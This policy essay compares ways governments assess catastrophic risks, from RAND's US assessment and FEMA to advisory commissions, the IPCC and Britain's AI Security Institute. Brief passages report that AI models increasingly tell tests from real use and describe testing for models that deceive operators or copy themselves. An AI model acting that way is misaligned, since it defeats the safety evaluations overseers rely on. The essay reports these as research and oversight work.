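*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It summarises unclassified literature found by searching research databases. For each hazard, it examines how a catastrophe could happen, what harm it would do, what people could do about it and how good the evidence is. Besides deaths, it counts damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of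 basic human capabilities, because a disaster that killed relatively few people could still be a catastrophe if it ended orderly government.

They found that human activity had increased the overall risk in recent years and that the risk would probably keep rising over the next decade. The risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes should stay the same or fall, while those from nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI appear to be growing, though the team could not say by how much for AI.

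The quality of the evidence varies greatly. Objects about 3 kilometres wide, large enough to devastate the planet, strike roughly once every 10 million years. A supereruption has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of occurring in any year, or roughly 1 in 500 over thirty years. The team put the probability of warming above 4°C at less than 1%. Published estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%. Willis and colleagues gave no probability for an AI catastrophe and called its likelihood deeply uncertain, because it depends on human decisions and there is little data or rigorous modelling.

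The options for reducing the risks vary just as much. Willis and colleagues knew of no credible way to prevent a supereruption. For AI, they list pausing development until developers have safety protocols among the possible measures. A legislator would find a pause hard to propose, but can now cite a government-funded study that includes it.

The law also requires expert estimates of the combined risk from all threats over the next thirty years. RAND's list of its tasks omits these estimates, and its summary of findings gives no combined figure. The law allows officials to skip estimates for individual threats where these are not "reasonably feasible and credible", but it makes no such exception for the total.

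Willis and colleagues describe the chain of events behind each danger, which shows where somebody could intervene, instead of focusing on probabilities. They argue that there is little evidence from which to calculate a probability, because some of the dangers are new and others last struck in the distant past. Asking experts for structured estimates would probably not help with risks that they barely understand. The six hazards also arise in such different ways that ranking them by one number would hide more than it revealed.

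These are good reasons to distrust a single figure, especially for AI, but weaker reasons to publish no range. Budget officials have to divide money between asteroids and pandemics anyway, and without an estimate they will do so by habit. The assessment cites *Forecasting Existential Risks*, a study based on a 2022 tournament that collected such numbers. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 6%, and the median forecaster with a strong record put it at about 1%. Knowing about that gap would be useful to a legislator. Official figures from 2024 would also have given the next report a baseline for judging whether the total risk had grown.

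The assessment is also narrower in scope than the law. The law requires a comprehensive list of potential threats, including very unlikely ones, and names six kinds as examples, the last being emerging technologies in general. RAND treated those six as its assignment and, under emerging technologies, looked only at AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of living organisms), though it recommended watching for new dangers. A drafter who wants officials to look beyond the familiar threats should make that search a separate task.

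The speed of AI development is a bigger problem. RAND's literature searches stopped at the end of 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT, and the next report is not due until December 2033. Officials who rely on the AI chapter are already working from old evidence, although the chapter on supervolcanoes will still be useful in 2033.

Cremer and Kemp object that people in this field build their own values into their advice. RAND did more to meet this objection than might be expected. Jason Matheny, who then headed RAND and had earlier written a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction, advised the project. But the assessment sets out the case against putting distant generations first, including the complaint that talk of AI catastrophe diverts attention from harms that AI already causes.

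It is also unclear whether the government has adopted any of the assessment. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, described it as a publication of the Department of Homeland Security, but RAND states that the results do not necessarily reflect the department's opinion or policy. The law requires a report from the Secretary. If the Secretary only passes on a contractor's study, the government never has to say whether it agrees with the study, and Congress has no official position to question.

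### The missing response plan

There is no public evidence that the government has written the annex, held the exercise to test it or sent Congress the follow-up report. Nor is there any sign of the recommendations for further action that the Act also requires, again without setting a deadline. Some of this work may have been done but not published, because Congress removed the requirement to make the strategy public.

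FEMA has held large exercises since 2022, but their published scenarios are ordinary disasters by comparison. Every two years it runs a National Level Exercise with other agencies, states and companies. The 2024 exercise was planned around a hurricane in Hawaii and cyberattacks in Guam (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The next began in April 2026 and will end in 2027. It concerns damage to critical infrastructure from cyberattacks carried out with a terrorist organisation's help (Congressional Research Service, *National Level Exercises*, 2026). That resembles one of the annex's assumptions but does not show that anyone is testing the annex. The Act's exercise does not have to be a National Level Exercise, so a smaller one could have taken place with little publicity.

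Outsiders might learn little even from a completed exercise, because the government does not release the results of National Level Exercises, according to Legis1, a legislative news service. In May 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that FEMA had no formal way to track the lessons from exercises and whether anyone acted on them. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, accepted the criticism and set up a system to track them.

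FEMA's future is uncertain too. President Trump has suggested dissolving the agency in its current form, and bills in Congress range from making it an independent cabinet-level agency to abolishing it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026). *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission* (Gardner, 2026) reported that FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, issued a memorandum in late September 2026 that essentially redefined "emergency management". The duty remains in force unless Congress repeals it, but an agency that might be abolished is unlikely to prioritise an undated plan for the collapse of civilisation.

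### Britain's risk register

Britain has assessed national risks for longer, without a comparable law. The government first published a National Risk Register in 2008 as the public version of a classified assessment. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 obliges local bodies such as councils and fire services to assess risks in their areas, but no statute makes central government publish the national register. Labour, coalition and Conservative governments have all published it anyway. One likely reason is that councils, emergency services and companies use it in their own planning and would notice if publication stopped. Few people need RAND's assessment for their everyday work in the same way.

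The 2023 register covers 89 risks. For each one, officials describe a reasonable worst case, the worst version they consider plausible, and score its likelihood and impact from one to five. This method works well for floods and power cuts but shows little about extinction. The highest band for deaths begins at just over 1,000, so by that measure a disaster that killed 2,000 people scores the same as one that killed everyone in the country. The register also lists AI among the slow-moving problems that other parts of government handle.

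A regular public assessment can still be badly wrong. The 2017 edition put deaths in Britain at between 20,000 and 750,000 for an influenza pandemic, but at up to 100 for a new infectious disease. Covid-19, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000. Officials had chosen one scenario for each hazard, and planners prepared for that scenario instead of the range of diseases that might appear. The influenza plans helped somewhat, but planners had assumed that the virus would spread whatever the government did, so the plans included little about containing it.

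In 2020 the House of Lords set up a committee to examine how the government prepared for extreme risks. Its December 2021 report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, criticised the system as too secretive and too focused on the short term. Officials judged the likelihood of an event over only two years, so a disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year looked minor, even though it has a 63% chance of happening within a century. The committee proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer.

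The government did not create that office, but in 2022 it set up a smaller resilience directorate in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. It also extended the period to five years for accidents and natural hazards, published much more detail in the 2023 register and promised Parliament an annual statement on risk. Some of this might have happened without the inquiry, because Covid had discredited the old system. But the Lords had specific proposals ready while ministers were under pressure to change that system, and the government was most likely to adopt the cheapest ones.

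### Reports that nobody has to act on

Officials can complete any of these assessments competently, send the report to the right committee and carry on as before. The American law makes this easy because it doesn't require anyone to accept or reject RAND's recommendations, ties no budget to them and sets no deadline for the one plan that should follow. The report may even weaken the case for further action, just as creating a testing institute without powers can.

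Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 offers a better model. It requires the government to assess the risks from climate change at least every five years, then give Parliament a programme setting out its objectives, policies and timetable for dealing with those risks. Governments published assessments in 2012, 2017 and 2022, each followed about a year and a half later by a programme for England. The Act doesn't guarantee that a programme will be good. Campaigners challenged the 2023 programme in court as too weak and lost in October 2024, but the government had to publish something specific enough for them to challenge.

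Congress could fix much of the law with one sentence in a later defence bill that sets a deadline for the annex. A second sentence could require the Secretary to respond publicly to each recommendation and explain any refusal. Neither change would regulate a company or require a large budget, so both should be about as easy to pass as the original Act. The chair of a congressional committee can act sooner, without a new law, by asking the Government Accountability Office to find out whether anyone has started writing the annex.

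## Setting up an advisory body or commission

An advisory body studies a question, reports its findings and makes recommendations, but it cannot give orders. Congress has created more than 170 temporary commissions since 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026), and it usually doesn't have to act on their reports or even respond to them. As a candidate in 2008, Barack Obama called appointing a commission "the oldest Washington stunt in the book". Politicians like commissions partly because appointing one looks like action and postpones a decision.

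Experts can publish reports on their own, but the political scientist Jordan Tama argues that an official body can add the political credibility they lack. When eminent Republicans and Democrats sign the same report, he argues in *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, other politicians conclude that its proposals are both sound and safe to support. The proposals need not be new. The idea of a single director for all US intelligence agencies dates to at least 1971, but Congress created the post only in 2004, after the commission on the 9/11 attacks recommended it.

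A commission can also prepare a proposal for others to use later. In January 2001 a panel led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned that an attack on American soil was likely within 25 years, and proposed a homeland security agency. The press barely reported it and the new Bush administration largely ignored it. After the September 11 attacks eight months later, Senator Joseph Lieberman took up the proposal, and in November 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security. *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (Tama, 2011) cites a congressional aide who said the department would not exist without the commission. But the commission did not prevent the attack it had warned of, so waiting for a disaster makes sense only for dangers that come in smaller versions first, as pandemics do.

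### Tama's study of 51 commissions

To find out when commissions matter, Tama examined all 51 that reported on US national security from 1981 through 2006. He included only temporary panels with at least one private citizen as a member, no formal powers and at most four years to produce a final report.

Tama measured each commission's influence in two ways. He identified its main proposals and checked whether the government adopted them, at least in part, within two years. He and the 209 commissioners, staff and officials he interviewed also rated commissions' impact from one (none) to five (very large). The median score was 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 panel on the assignment of women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33. Tama then used statistical tests to separate the effects of different conditions.

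A crisis, which he defines as a disaster or a government scandal, mattered most. It makes existing policy unpopular and leaves politicians looking for an alternative, which a commission can provide. Without a crisis, agencies and interest groups that like things as they are can usually block change. So panels that presidents appoint to deflect blame tend to cause more reform than panels set up to change policy. In 2004 President Bush created a commission on the faulty intelligence about Iraqi weapons, largely to protect his re-election campaign. Its report led to a new national security branch within the FBI, over the FBI director's objections.

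Commissions with narrow mandates also did better, since their members could agree more easily and had fewer proposals to promote. Commissions appointed by the executive branch did better too, because Congress takes longer to choose members, and the political mood may have changed by the time its commissions report. In *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, Tama (2011) also tested whether panels with more expertise have more influence, and concluded that political credibility matters more. This puts a group whose main asset is its knowledge at a disadvantage.

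According to *Recipe for Success* (2025), by the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, executive commissions formed after a crisis had about half of their recommendations implemented, compared with about 31% fully adopted for commissions formed without one. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the higher one may include partial adoption and reflects the executive branch's speed as well as the crisis.

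Tama considers unanimity very important, although it was not one of the three conditions he set out to test. More than two-thirds of the panels he studied were unanimous. The two investigations of the 9/11 attacks, first by a joint inquiry of two congressional committees and then by the 9/11 Commission, allow a rough comparison. Some of the inquiry's members dissented harshly and its proposals attracted little support, while the commission's ten members all signed their report. The comparison exaggerates the effect of unanimity, though, because the commissioners also lobbied hard for their proposals and continued with private money after the commission closed. Panels with uncontroversial subjects also find it easier both to agree and to get their proposals adopted.

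Three reviewers debated the study with Tama in Holsti, Dahl and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (2012). Loch Johnson questioned the impact scores, which rest on a median of six interviews and in some cases only two. A 2000 commission on terrorism scored 3.08, although the government had adopted none of its main proposals a year and a half later. A 1996 commission on intelligence scored lower, at 2.78, though Johnson credits it with many quiet improvements. Johnson had worked for the intelligence commission, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the terrorism commission's score does look odd.

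A bigger limitation is that Tama counts a proposal as a success once the government adopts it, whether or not it then works. For example, the 9/11 Commission's proposals led to a privacy and civil liberties board that another reviewer, Glenn Hastedt, described as virtually invisible under both Bush and Obama. The political scientist Amy Zegart, who looked for implementation instead of adoption, found that intelligence commissions achieved very little in the 1990s. Counting adopted proposals also makes panels look successful when they ask for what the government already intended to do.

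Reformers working on existential risk usually have no crisis to exploit, so they can probably expect about a third. That is still good value, since these commissions cost $3 million on average.

### A commission that succeeded without a crisis

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission did much better than that. Congress created it in 2018 to develop a strategy against cyberattacks before a catastrophic one happened, which is close to what an expert minority would want for pandemics or AI. FDD reports that within two years of the commission's March 2020 report, the government had wholly or partly implemented 58% of its 82 recommendations. FDD has an interest in a high figure because it houses the commission's successor, which assesses the implementation. But outsiders can check which provisions became law. FDD counts 22 of the commission's provisions in the defence act for 2021, and Tama counts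 25 in Good Authority's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*.

The commission's staff turned 54 of the recommendations into more than 250 pages of draft legislation that a legislator could insert into a bill. Four of the 14 commissioners were sitting members of Congress, including Representative Jim Langevin, who chaired a subcommittee that helped write the annual defence bill. Another four came from the executive branch, so departments had already argued about the proposals before the report appeared.

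The commission was also lucky that neither party had a fixed position on cybersecurity, and that the pandemic disrupted other groups' lobbying just as legislators were looking for material for the defence bill. Its staff also chose proposals with political compromise in mind, and the executive director estimated that 30% of them came from meetings with industry and other outsiders. An AI commission that worked this way would also have a high share of its proposals adopted, but it might never propose anything that developers strongly opposed.

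### Choices in designing the body

Tama and the Solarium staff disagree about whether sitting politicians should serve on a commission. Tama prefers respected former politicians, who have less reason to please their party. In 2010 a commission on the federal debt had 12 serving members of Congress among its 18 members. Only 11 members endorsed the final plan, and Congress did not adopt it. The Solarium staff thought that having serving subcommittee chairs on their commission made the biggest difference. The two commissions probably fared differently because the parties had fought over taxes and spending for decades but had hardly begun to fight over cybersecurity. Sitting legislators are therefore a good choice for a commission on asteroids or DNA screening, but they become a liability once the parties take sides, as they may on AI.

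A minister who appoints every member will probably trust the advice, but opponents can dismiss it. If both parties choose the members, the report is more credible, but the panel takes longer to form and is more likely to split.

A temporary commission can attract busy, eminent people because the work will end. Once it closes, nobody is responsible for following up on its proposals unless members raise money to continue, as the 9/11 Commission's members did. A standing body can check progress every year and keep its expertise, but it needs annual funding. Congress can close it by withholding that funding, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

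Members are mostly part-time, so the secretariat strongly influences the report. These are the permanent staff who do the research and write the drafts. The 9/11 Commission had 80 full-time paid employees. Staff on loan from ministries know how government works but may protect their home department. Recruitment is slow enough to ruin a short commission. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's executive director said that many commissions spend 12 to 18 months on what should take the first two months.

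How much an advisory body needs access to secret information depends on the risk it studies. A panel on supervolcanoes needs none, but one on engineered pandemics may need intelligence about foreign weapons programmes, and one on AI needs to know about models that companies have not released. Members with access can correct mistakes that outsiders cannot see. However, they need approval for what they publish, and readers have to accept some conclusions without seeing the evidence. The US Cyberspace Solarium Commission kept its final report unclassified so that companies and legislators could use it.

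Finally, the law can require the government to answer in public. The table shows how five bodies differ on some of these points.

| Body | Duration | Who chooses the members | Who controls the text | Must a government reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Climate Change Committee | Standing | British and devolved ministers | The committee | Yes, to Parliament |
| US National Security Commission on AI | 2018 to 2021 | Administration officials and members of Congress | The commission | No |
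| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Standing | Governments and organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of experts selects them | Scientists write the reports, and governments approve the summaries | No |
| International AI Safety Report | New editions since 2024 | The chair recruits the writers, and governments nominate advisers | The chair and writers | No |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Standing, with three-year terms | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The panel | No |

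### The Climate Change Committee and the duty to respond

The Climate Change Act 2008 made the Climate Change Committee a permanent part of British government. The committee recommends a 2050 emissions target and a series of five-year limits called carbon budgets, but Parliament sets both (LSE, *The role and influence of the UK's Committee on Climate Change*, 2018). The committee also reports to Parliament every year on progress.

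Ministers can reject the committee's advice, but they must respond publicly. Under section 3 of the *Climate Change Act 2008*, they must publish their reasons if they change the 2050 target in a way the committee did not recommend. The part of the Act headed *The Committee on Climate Change* also requires a minister to answer the points in each progress report by 15 October of the same year. The minister can extend that deadline by an order that stands unless Parliament objects. The UK government (2023) published its answer to the 2022 report on 30 March 2023, more than five months after the usual date.

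The government's answer may be weak, as may the programmes that the Act requires on climate risks, but critics can compare both with what the government does next. The committee's best-known success came in 2019, when it recommended cutting net emissions to zero by 2050 and Parliament adopted the target the following month. Large climate protests had taken place in London that spring, so the committee doesn't deserve all the credit.

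The insiders who won the Act also had outside help. In 2005 the environmental group Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, a campaign for the Act. Nearly 200,000 people contacted their members of Parliament, and 412 of the 646 members signed a motion calling for a climate bill. The Conservatives, then in opposition, also wanted to look greener than the government. A committee on extinction risk would have no such movement behind it, but it would also need less support. The Act committed the whole economy to lower emissions, whereas a duty to answer a committee would take up only some officials' time.

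The Climate Change Act had broad support in 2008, but in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if her party won the next election, which is due by August 2029. Theresa May, the former prime minister whose government adopted the 2050 target, called this a catastrophic mistake. Reform UK also wants to abandon the target. Repeal would end the carbon budgets and the committee's statutory basis. The dispute is mainly about the cost of the targets. A committee without targets might have avoided it, but would have had much less influence on energy policy.

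### The National Security Commission on AI

Langevin and Representative Elise Stefanik, the senior Republican on his subcommittee, also led the effort to create a commission on AI through the defence act for 2019, according to MeriTalk's *Reps. Langevin, Stefanik Incorporating AI Recommendations, Growing Workforce in FY 2022 NDAA*. The commission therefore had two sponsors well placed to advance its proposals before it hired anyone, and they put those proposals into later defence bills.

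The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) published its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) in March 2020, a year before its final report, with legislative language in an appendix. A former spokesperson told The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021) that Congress included 19 of the commission's recommendations in the defence act for 2021, while ExecutiveGov (2021) gives the commission's own count as "over 19". The Batch also mentions "over 190 laws" in 2021, which cannot be right because Congress passed fewer than 100 that year.

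The members approved the final report unanimously in March 2021, as Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021) records. NSCAI's *Final Report* again came with draft laws, and it added draft executive orders. The executive director told Defense Daily that the commission then planned to spend about six months promoting its proposals to the White House, Congress and the Pentagon. The commission closed that October.

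This is an impressive record for a body with no powers, but the measures Congress enacted included testing recruits' computational thinking, funding AI research outside defence and training personnel departments to find AI talent. All of them help the United States develop or use AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New Commission* (2018) notes that Congress had asked the commission to consider the risks of military AI and their implications for international law. Yet the final report recommended developing fully autonomous weapons, for use only when commanders authorised them in accordance with international law. Critics said its approach could start an arms race.

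The choice of members made this outcome more likely. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the commission, and the 15 members included executives from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Reformers can copy its methods, but they should settle the mandate and the rules for appointments before they ask Congress for a commission. If they leave both open, companies and defence officials may use those methods to speed up the technology that worries the reformers.

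### Government approval at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988, gives governments a direct part in writing its reports. Every five to seven years, hundreds of scientists assess published research for the IPCC, which does none of its own. They work in three groups, which cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways of limiting it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how the scientists reach agreement through repeated discussion instead of votes. They express uncertainty in standard terms tied to probability ranges, so "likely" always means at least 66%.

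Scientists control the long reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but government delegates approve each summary for policymakers line by line, and a sentence stays in only if no delegation maintains an objection. The scientists are in the room and can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying report, so governments cannot easily insert a falsehood, though they can remove accurate findings they dislike. In 2014, delegates deleted charts from one summary that grouped countries' emissions by income, because some feared the charts would affect negotiations over which countries should cut emissions most.

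A government that has approved the summary of an IPCC report finds it hard to dispute the science later. The IPCC's reports gave negotiators a common set of facts for the 1997 Kyoto Protocol and the 2015 Paris Agreement. But approving a summary doesn't oblige governments to act. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, and two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN conference "welcome" the report. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC.

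### The international panels on AI

The International AI Safety Report is modelled on the IPCC's reviews of evidence, but governments do not approve it line by line. They commissioned it at the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, leads it. It summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how to manage them, and it makes no policy recommendations. For the first full edition, in January 2025, Bengio led 96 experts, including an advisory panel with nominees from 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD, but the writers had the final say on the content.

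This makes it much faster than the IPCC. A second edition followed in February 2026, in time for a summit in India. It found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes safety tests less reliable. The writers can also use work that has not passed peer review if they judge it sound. They need to, because AI research goes out of date quickly, but this makes the report easier for a hostile government to dismiss.

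Politicians' interest in AI safety faded while the writers were working on the report. By the time the first edition reached the 2025 summit in Paris, the organisers had dropped "safety" from the event's name, and US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The report's clearest effect on law is indirect. California's expert working group drew on it in 2025, before the state passed its safety law. Bengio also helped to draft the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. In both cases the evidence reached lawmakers through experts who were already working on a specific text.

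The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has firmer official standing but less freedom from politics. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Each year they must present the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance with a summary that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The first Dialogue was due in Geneva in July 2026, so the panel has had little time to influence any law. It also lacks the support of the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

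### Whether scientific consensus moves policy

Many scientists expect governments to act once experts agree. Bommasani makes a careful version of this argument. He distinguishes between gathering evidence, summarising it and forming a consensus, which he defines as general agreement among experts based on rigorous evidence. He considers the International AI Safety Report the best summary available but says nobody is forming a consensus on AI policy. He proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, should do so.

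Climate policy shows that agreement among scientists is not enough by itself. The IPCC has reported with growing confidence since 1990, yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now about 60% higher than they were then. They might have risen further without the IPCC.

Governments don't always need a scientific panel to confirm a threat before they act. They signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, in September 1987. An international panel of scientists didn't confirm that these chemicals were to blame for the hole over Antarctica until March 1988. Negotiators had an easier task than on climate, because few companies made the chemicals and the largest, DuPont, had supported international limits since 1986. Organised opposition probably explains more of the difference between ozone and climate than the state of the science does.

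There is agreement about what AI researchers should study. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out research priorities in the second edition of the *Singapore Consensus*, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of competing American and Chinese companies. They describe it as "not a policy document". They also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. More agreement among researchers would not provide those incentives.

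Experts are far from agreeing on the probability of extinction, and a small group seeking reforms would be unwise to make its proposals depend on such agreement. A panel that has to agree on one number may settle on a vague phrase or leave the question out, but members with very different estimates can still support the same precaution.

### Independence and influence

Each way of giving a panel more influence also gives someone a chance to weaken its advice. Serving legislators on the panel can put its proposals into a bill, but they will avoid any that would embarrass their party. Officials can prepare their departments to act, but they can also discourage the panel from proposing changes their departments dislike. Company executives have knowledge that nobody else has, but they also have a stake in the result.

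Complete independence can also work against a commission. In 1968 a commission appointed by President Lyndon Johnson blamed white racism for riots in American cities. Its report sold more than two million copies, embarrassed the president and led to no significant change in policy. *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance*, a study of Chile from 1990 to 2022, argues that governments use expert commissions to escape blame, but avoid appointing them when handing authority to experts seems riskier than the blame. Sponsors who fear a panel they can't control may therefore never appoint one.

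Requiring ministers to respond avoids much of this trade-off, because they have to pay attention but can't edit the text. Reformers can also divide the work. Scientists alone would estimate the risks and publish their disagreements, and a separate group that included legislators and officials would turn the findings into draft laws. If the second group dropped a measure that the findings supported, readers could see the omission. An American commission could get most of these benefits from a few extra clauses that required the president to answer each recommendation within, say, six months and kept a small staff on for two years after the report to publish what the government had done about it.

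## Creating a dedicated office

A dedicated office is a standing unit of government with its own staff and budget, responsible for one named risk. A commission's staff leave when it finishes its report, but an office's staff are still there when the evidence changes, which on AI can happen within months. An office costs more than a panel, but its staff can run experiments as well as read about other people's, for example by spending a week trying to get a new AI model to help with a cyberattack. A separate line in the budget makes the office harder to neglect, because a minister who loses interest has to cut it openly.

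A dedicated office also gives legislators a named official to question. On 13 October 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then from four AI companies, and finally from Britain's AI Security Institute and senior officials (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

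### Choices to make before opening an office

An office that reports to a president or prime minister can get answers from other departments, but it may not outlast that leader's interest. A scientific agency offers more stability and colleagues who understand the work. NASA's planetary defence office, for instance, belongs to an agency that already runs telescopes and spacecraft. But the agency's head may see a new office as a distraction from older programmes, and an office several levels down has little chance of changing what the defence ministry does.

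Reformers also have to choose whether to create the office by a minister's decision or by statute. A willing minister can open one within months, without giving opponents a bill to amend, but a successor can undo the decision. A statute makes closure harder but does not guarantee money or staff, as Congress's Office of Technology Assessment and later the White House pandemic office showed. If the minister may be gone in a year, it makes sense to open the office first and seek a statute afterwards. The statute may then never come, because nobody has a pressing reason to spend parliamentary time on an office that already seems to work.

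An AI office may well need legal power to get information, because companies own the models and the records of what went wrong in testing. An office that tracks asteroids doesn't need this power, because nobody owns them. Compelling companies to share information requires a law that they may fight, and it can also make them less helpful. A firm that must hand over listed documents may send only those, and the office could miss concerns that engineers might have raised if they were cooperating willingly.

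Ordinary civil service pay will not attract many people who can test advanced AI. By adding a special allowance to the normal salary, the British institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. That is high for an official but well below what the leading companies pay. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government anyway.

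Most of the people with the right skills have worked for the companies or may do so later, so an office also needs rules on conflicts of interest. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records that Matt Clifford, a technology investor, was the prime minister's representative for the 2023 AI summit. He later advised the prime minister on AI. In 2026 Clifford took a global lobbying job with Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister. Clifford did not run the institute, but its staff could face similar choices. Banning staff from joining a company for a year or two after they leave would help, though it would put off some good applicants.

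The last choice is how many risks the office should cover. An office that covers every catastrophic risk needs specialists in volcanoes, viruses and software, and unless it is large, it will probably just summarise other people's research. An office for one risk can build its own expertise, but it has fewer allies when interest in that risk fades.

### How Britain got its institute

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the British government published plans for regulating AI that proposed no new regulator and no new law. That spring, experts who feared that AI could cause a catastrophe drew wide attention. Thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Ian Hogarth, who had invested in AI companies, argued in the *Financial Times* for slowing what he called a race to "God-like AI". Geoffrey Hinton, one of the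 field's most eminent scientists, left Google to speak freely about the danger. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

The experts won the backing of Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, and Michelle Donelan, the science secretary. In late April the government had announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the group that had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. At first its job was both to help Britain build and adopt advanced AI and to make AI safe. In May Sunak met the heads of the three companies in Downing Street. In June he announced a global summit on AI safety and appointed Hogarth to chair the taskforce. It then hired AI researchers, concentrated on safety and was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce.

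The government had already committed the £100 million, partly for another purpose, and the experts turned most of the effort towards safety. They also had an easy case to make. The taskforce needed no legislation, the sum was small for a national government, and the companies that might have objected were publicly asking for attention to the risk. Sunak also wanted a field in which Britain could lead the world. ChatGPT had put AI on the front pages, so this was not entirely quiet politics, but no large group of voters was asking for a testing institute.

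The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Sunak used the summit to turn the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. Its staff would test advanced systems, research ways of making them safe and share information with companies and other governments. They would look for four kinds of danger: help with cyberattacks or weapons, harms to society such as bias and manipulation, weak safeguards, and loss of human control. To assess the risk of losing control, they would test whether a system could deceive its operators or copy itself without help.

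The government also put in writing that the institute would not regulate, decide whether a company could release a model, or declare any system safe. These limits made the institute easy for companies to accept. They also had a scientific basis, because a test can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that none exists.

By May 2024 the AI Security Institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its *Fourth progress report*. It had also announced an office in San Francisco, close to the AI companies, and published Inspect, a free program for testing models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several other national institutes now use Inspect, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

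The Conservatives lost power in July 2024, but the new Labour government kept the institute. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The institute stopped working on bias and free speech, and started a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. The new name suited the politics of the time, as the Trump administration was openly hostile to talk of AI safety. Research on loss of control continued, so people worried about extinction lost little. But campaigners against discrimination, who had supported a wider remit, had less reason to defend the institute.

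### Testing models without a legal right to them

The institute has never had a legal right to see a company's model. In June 2023 Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models, and at Bletchley more companies accepted that governments could test models before release. But Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had still not given the institute their models in advance. Later that year, the British and American institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before they were released.

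Companies had good reasons to cooperate. The institute can draw on secret government knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, so it can check for dangers that a company's own staff may not know how to recognise. Companies also get free testing by skilled outsiders, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri say has uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. Labour had also promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, so companies had an interest in showing that voluntary arrangements worked.

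In September 2026 the arrangement failed for a reason outside British officials' control. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official said the aim was to secure US systems first. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. This was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The institute could not test models it did not receive, even though Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world (Stan, 2026).

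The White House withdrew the request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported the withdrawal on 12 October, citing the *Telegraph*. The British government confirmed the same day that the institute was evaluating the latest models.

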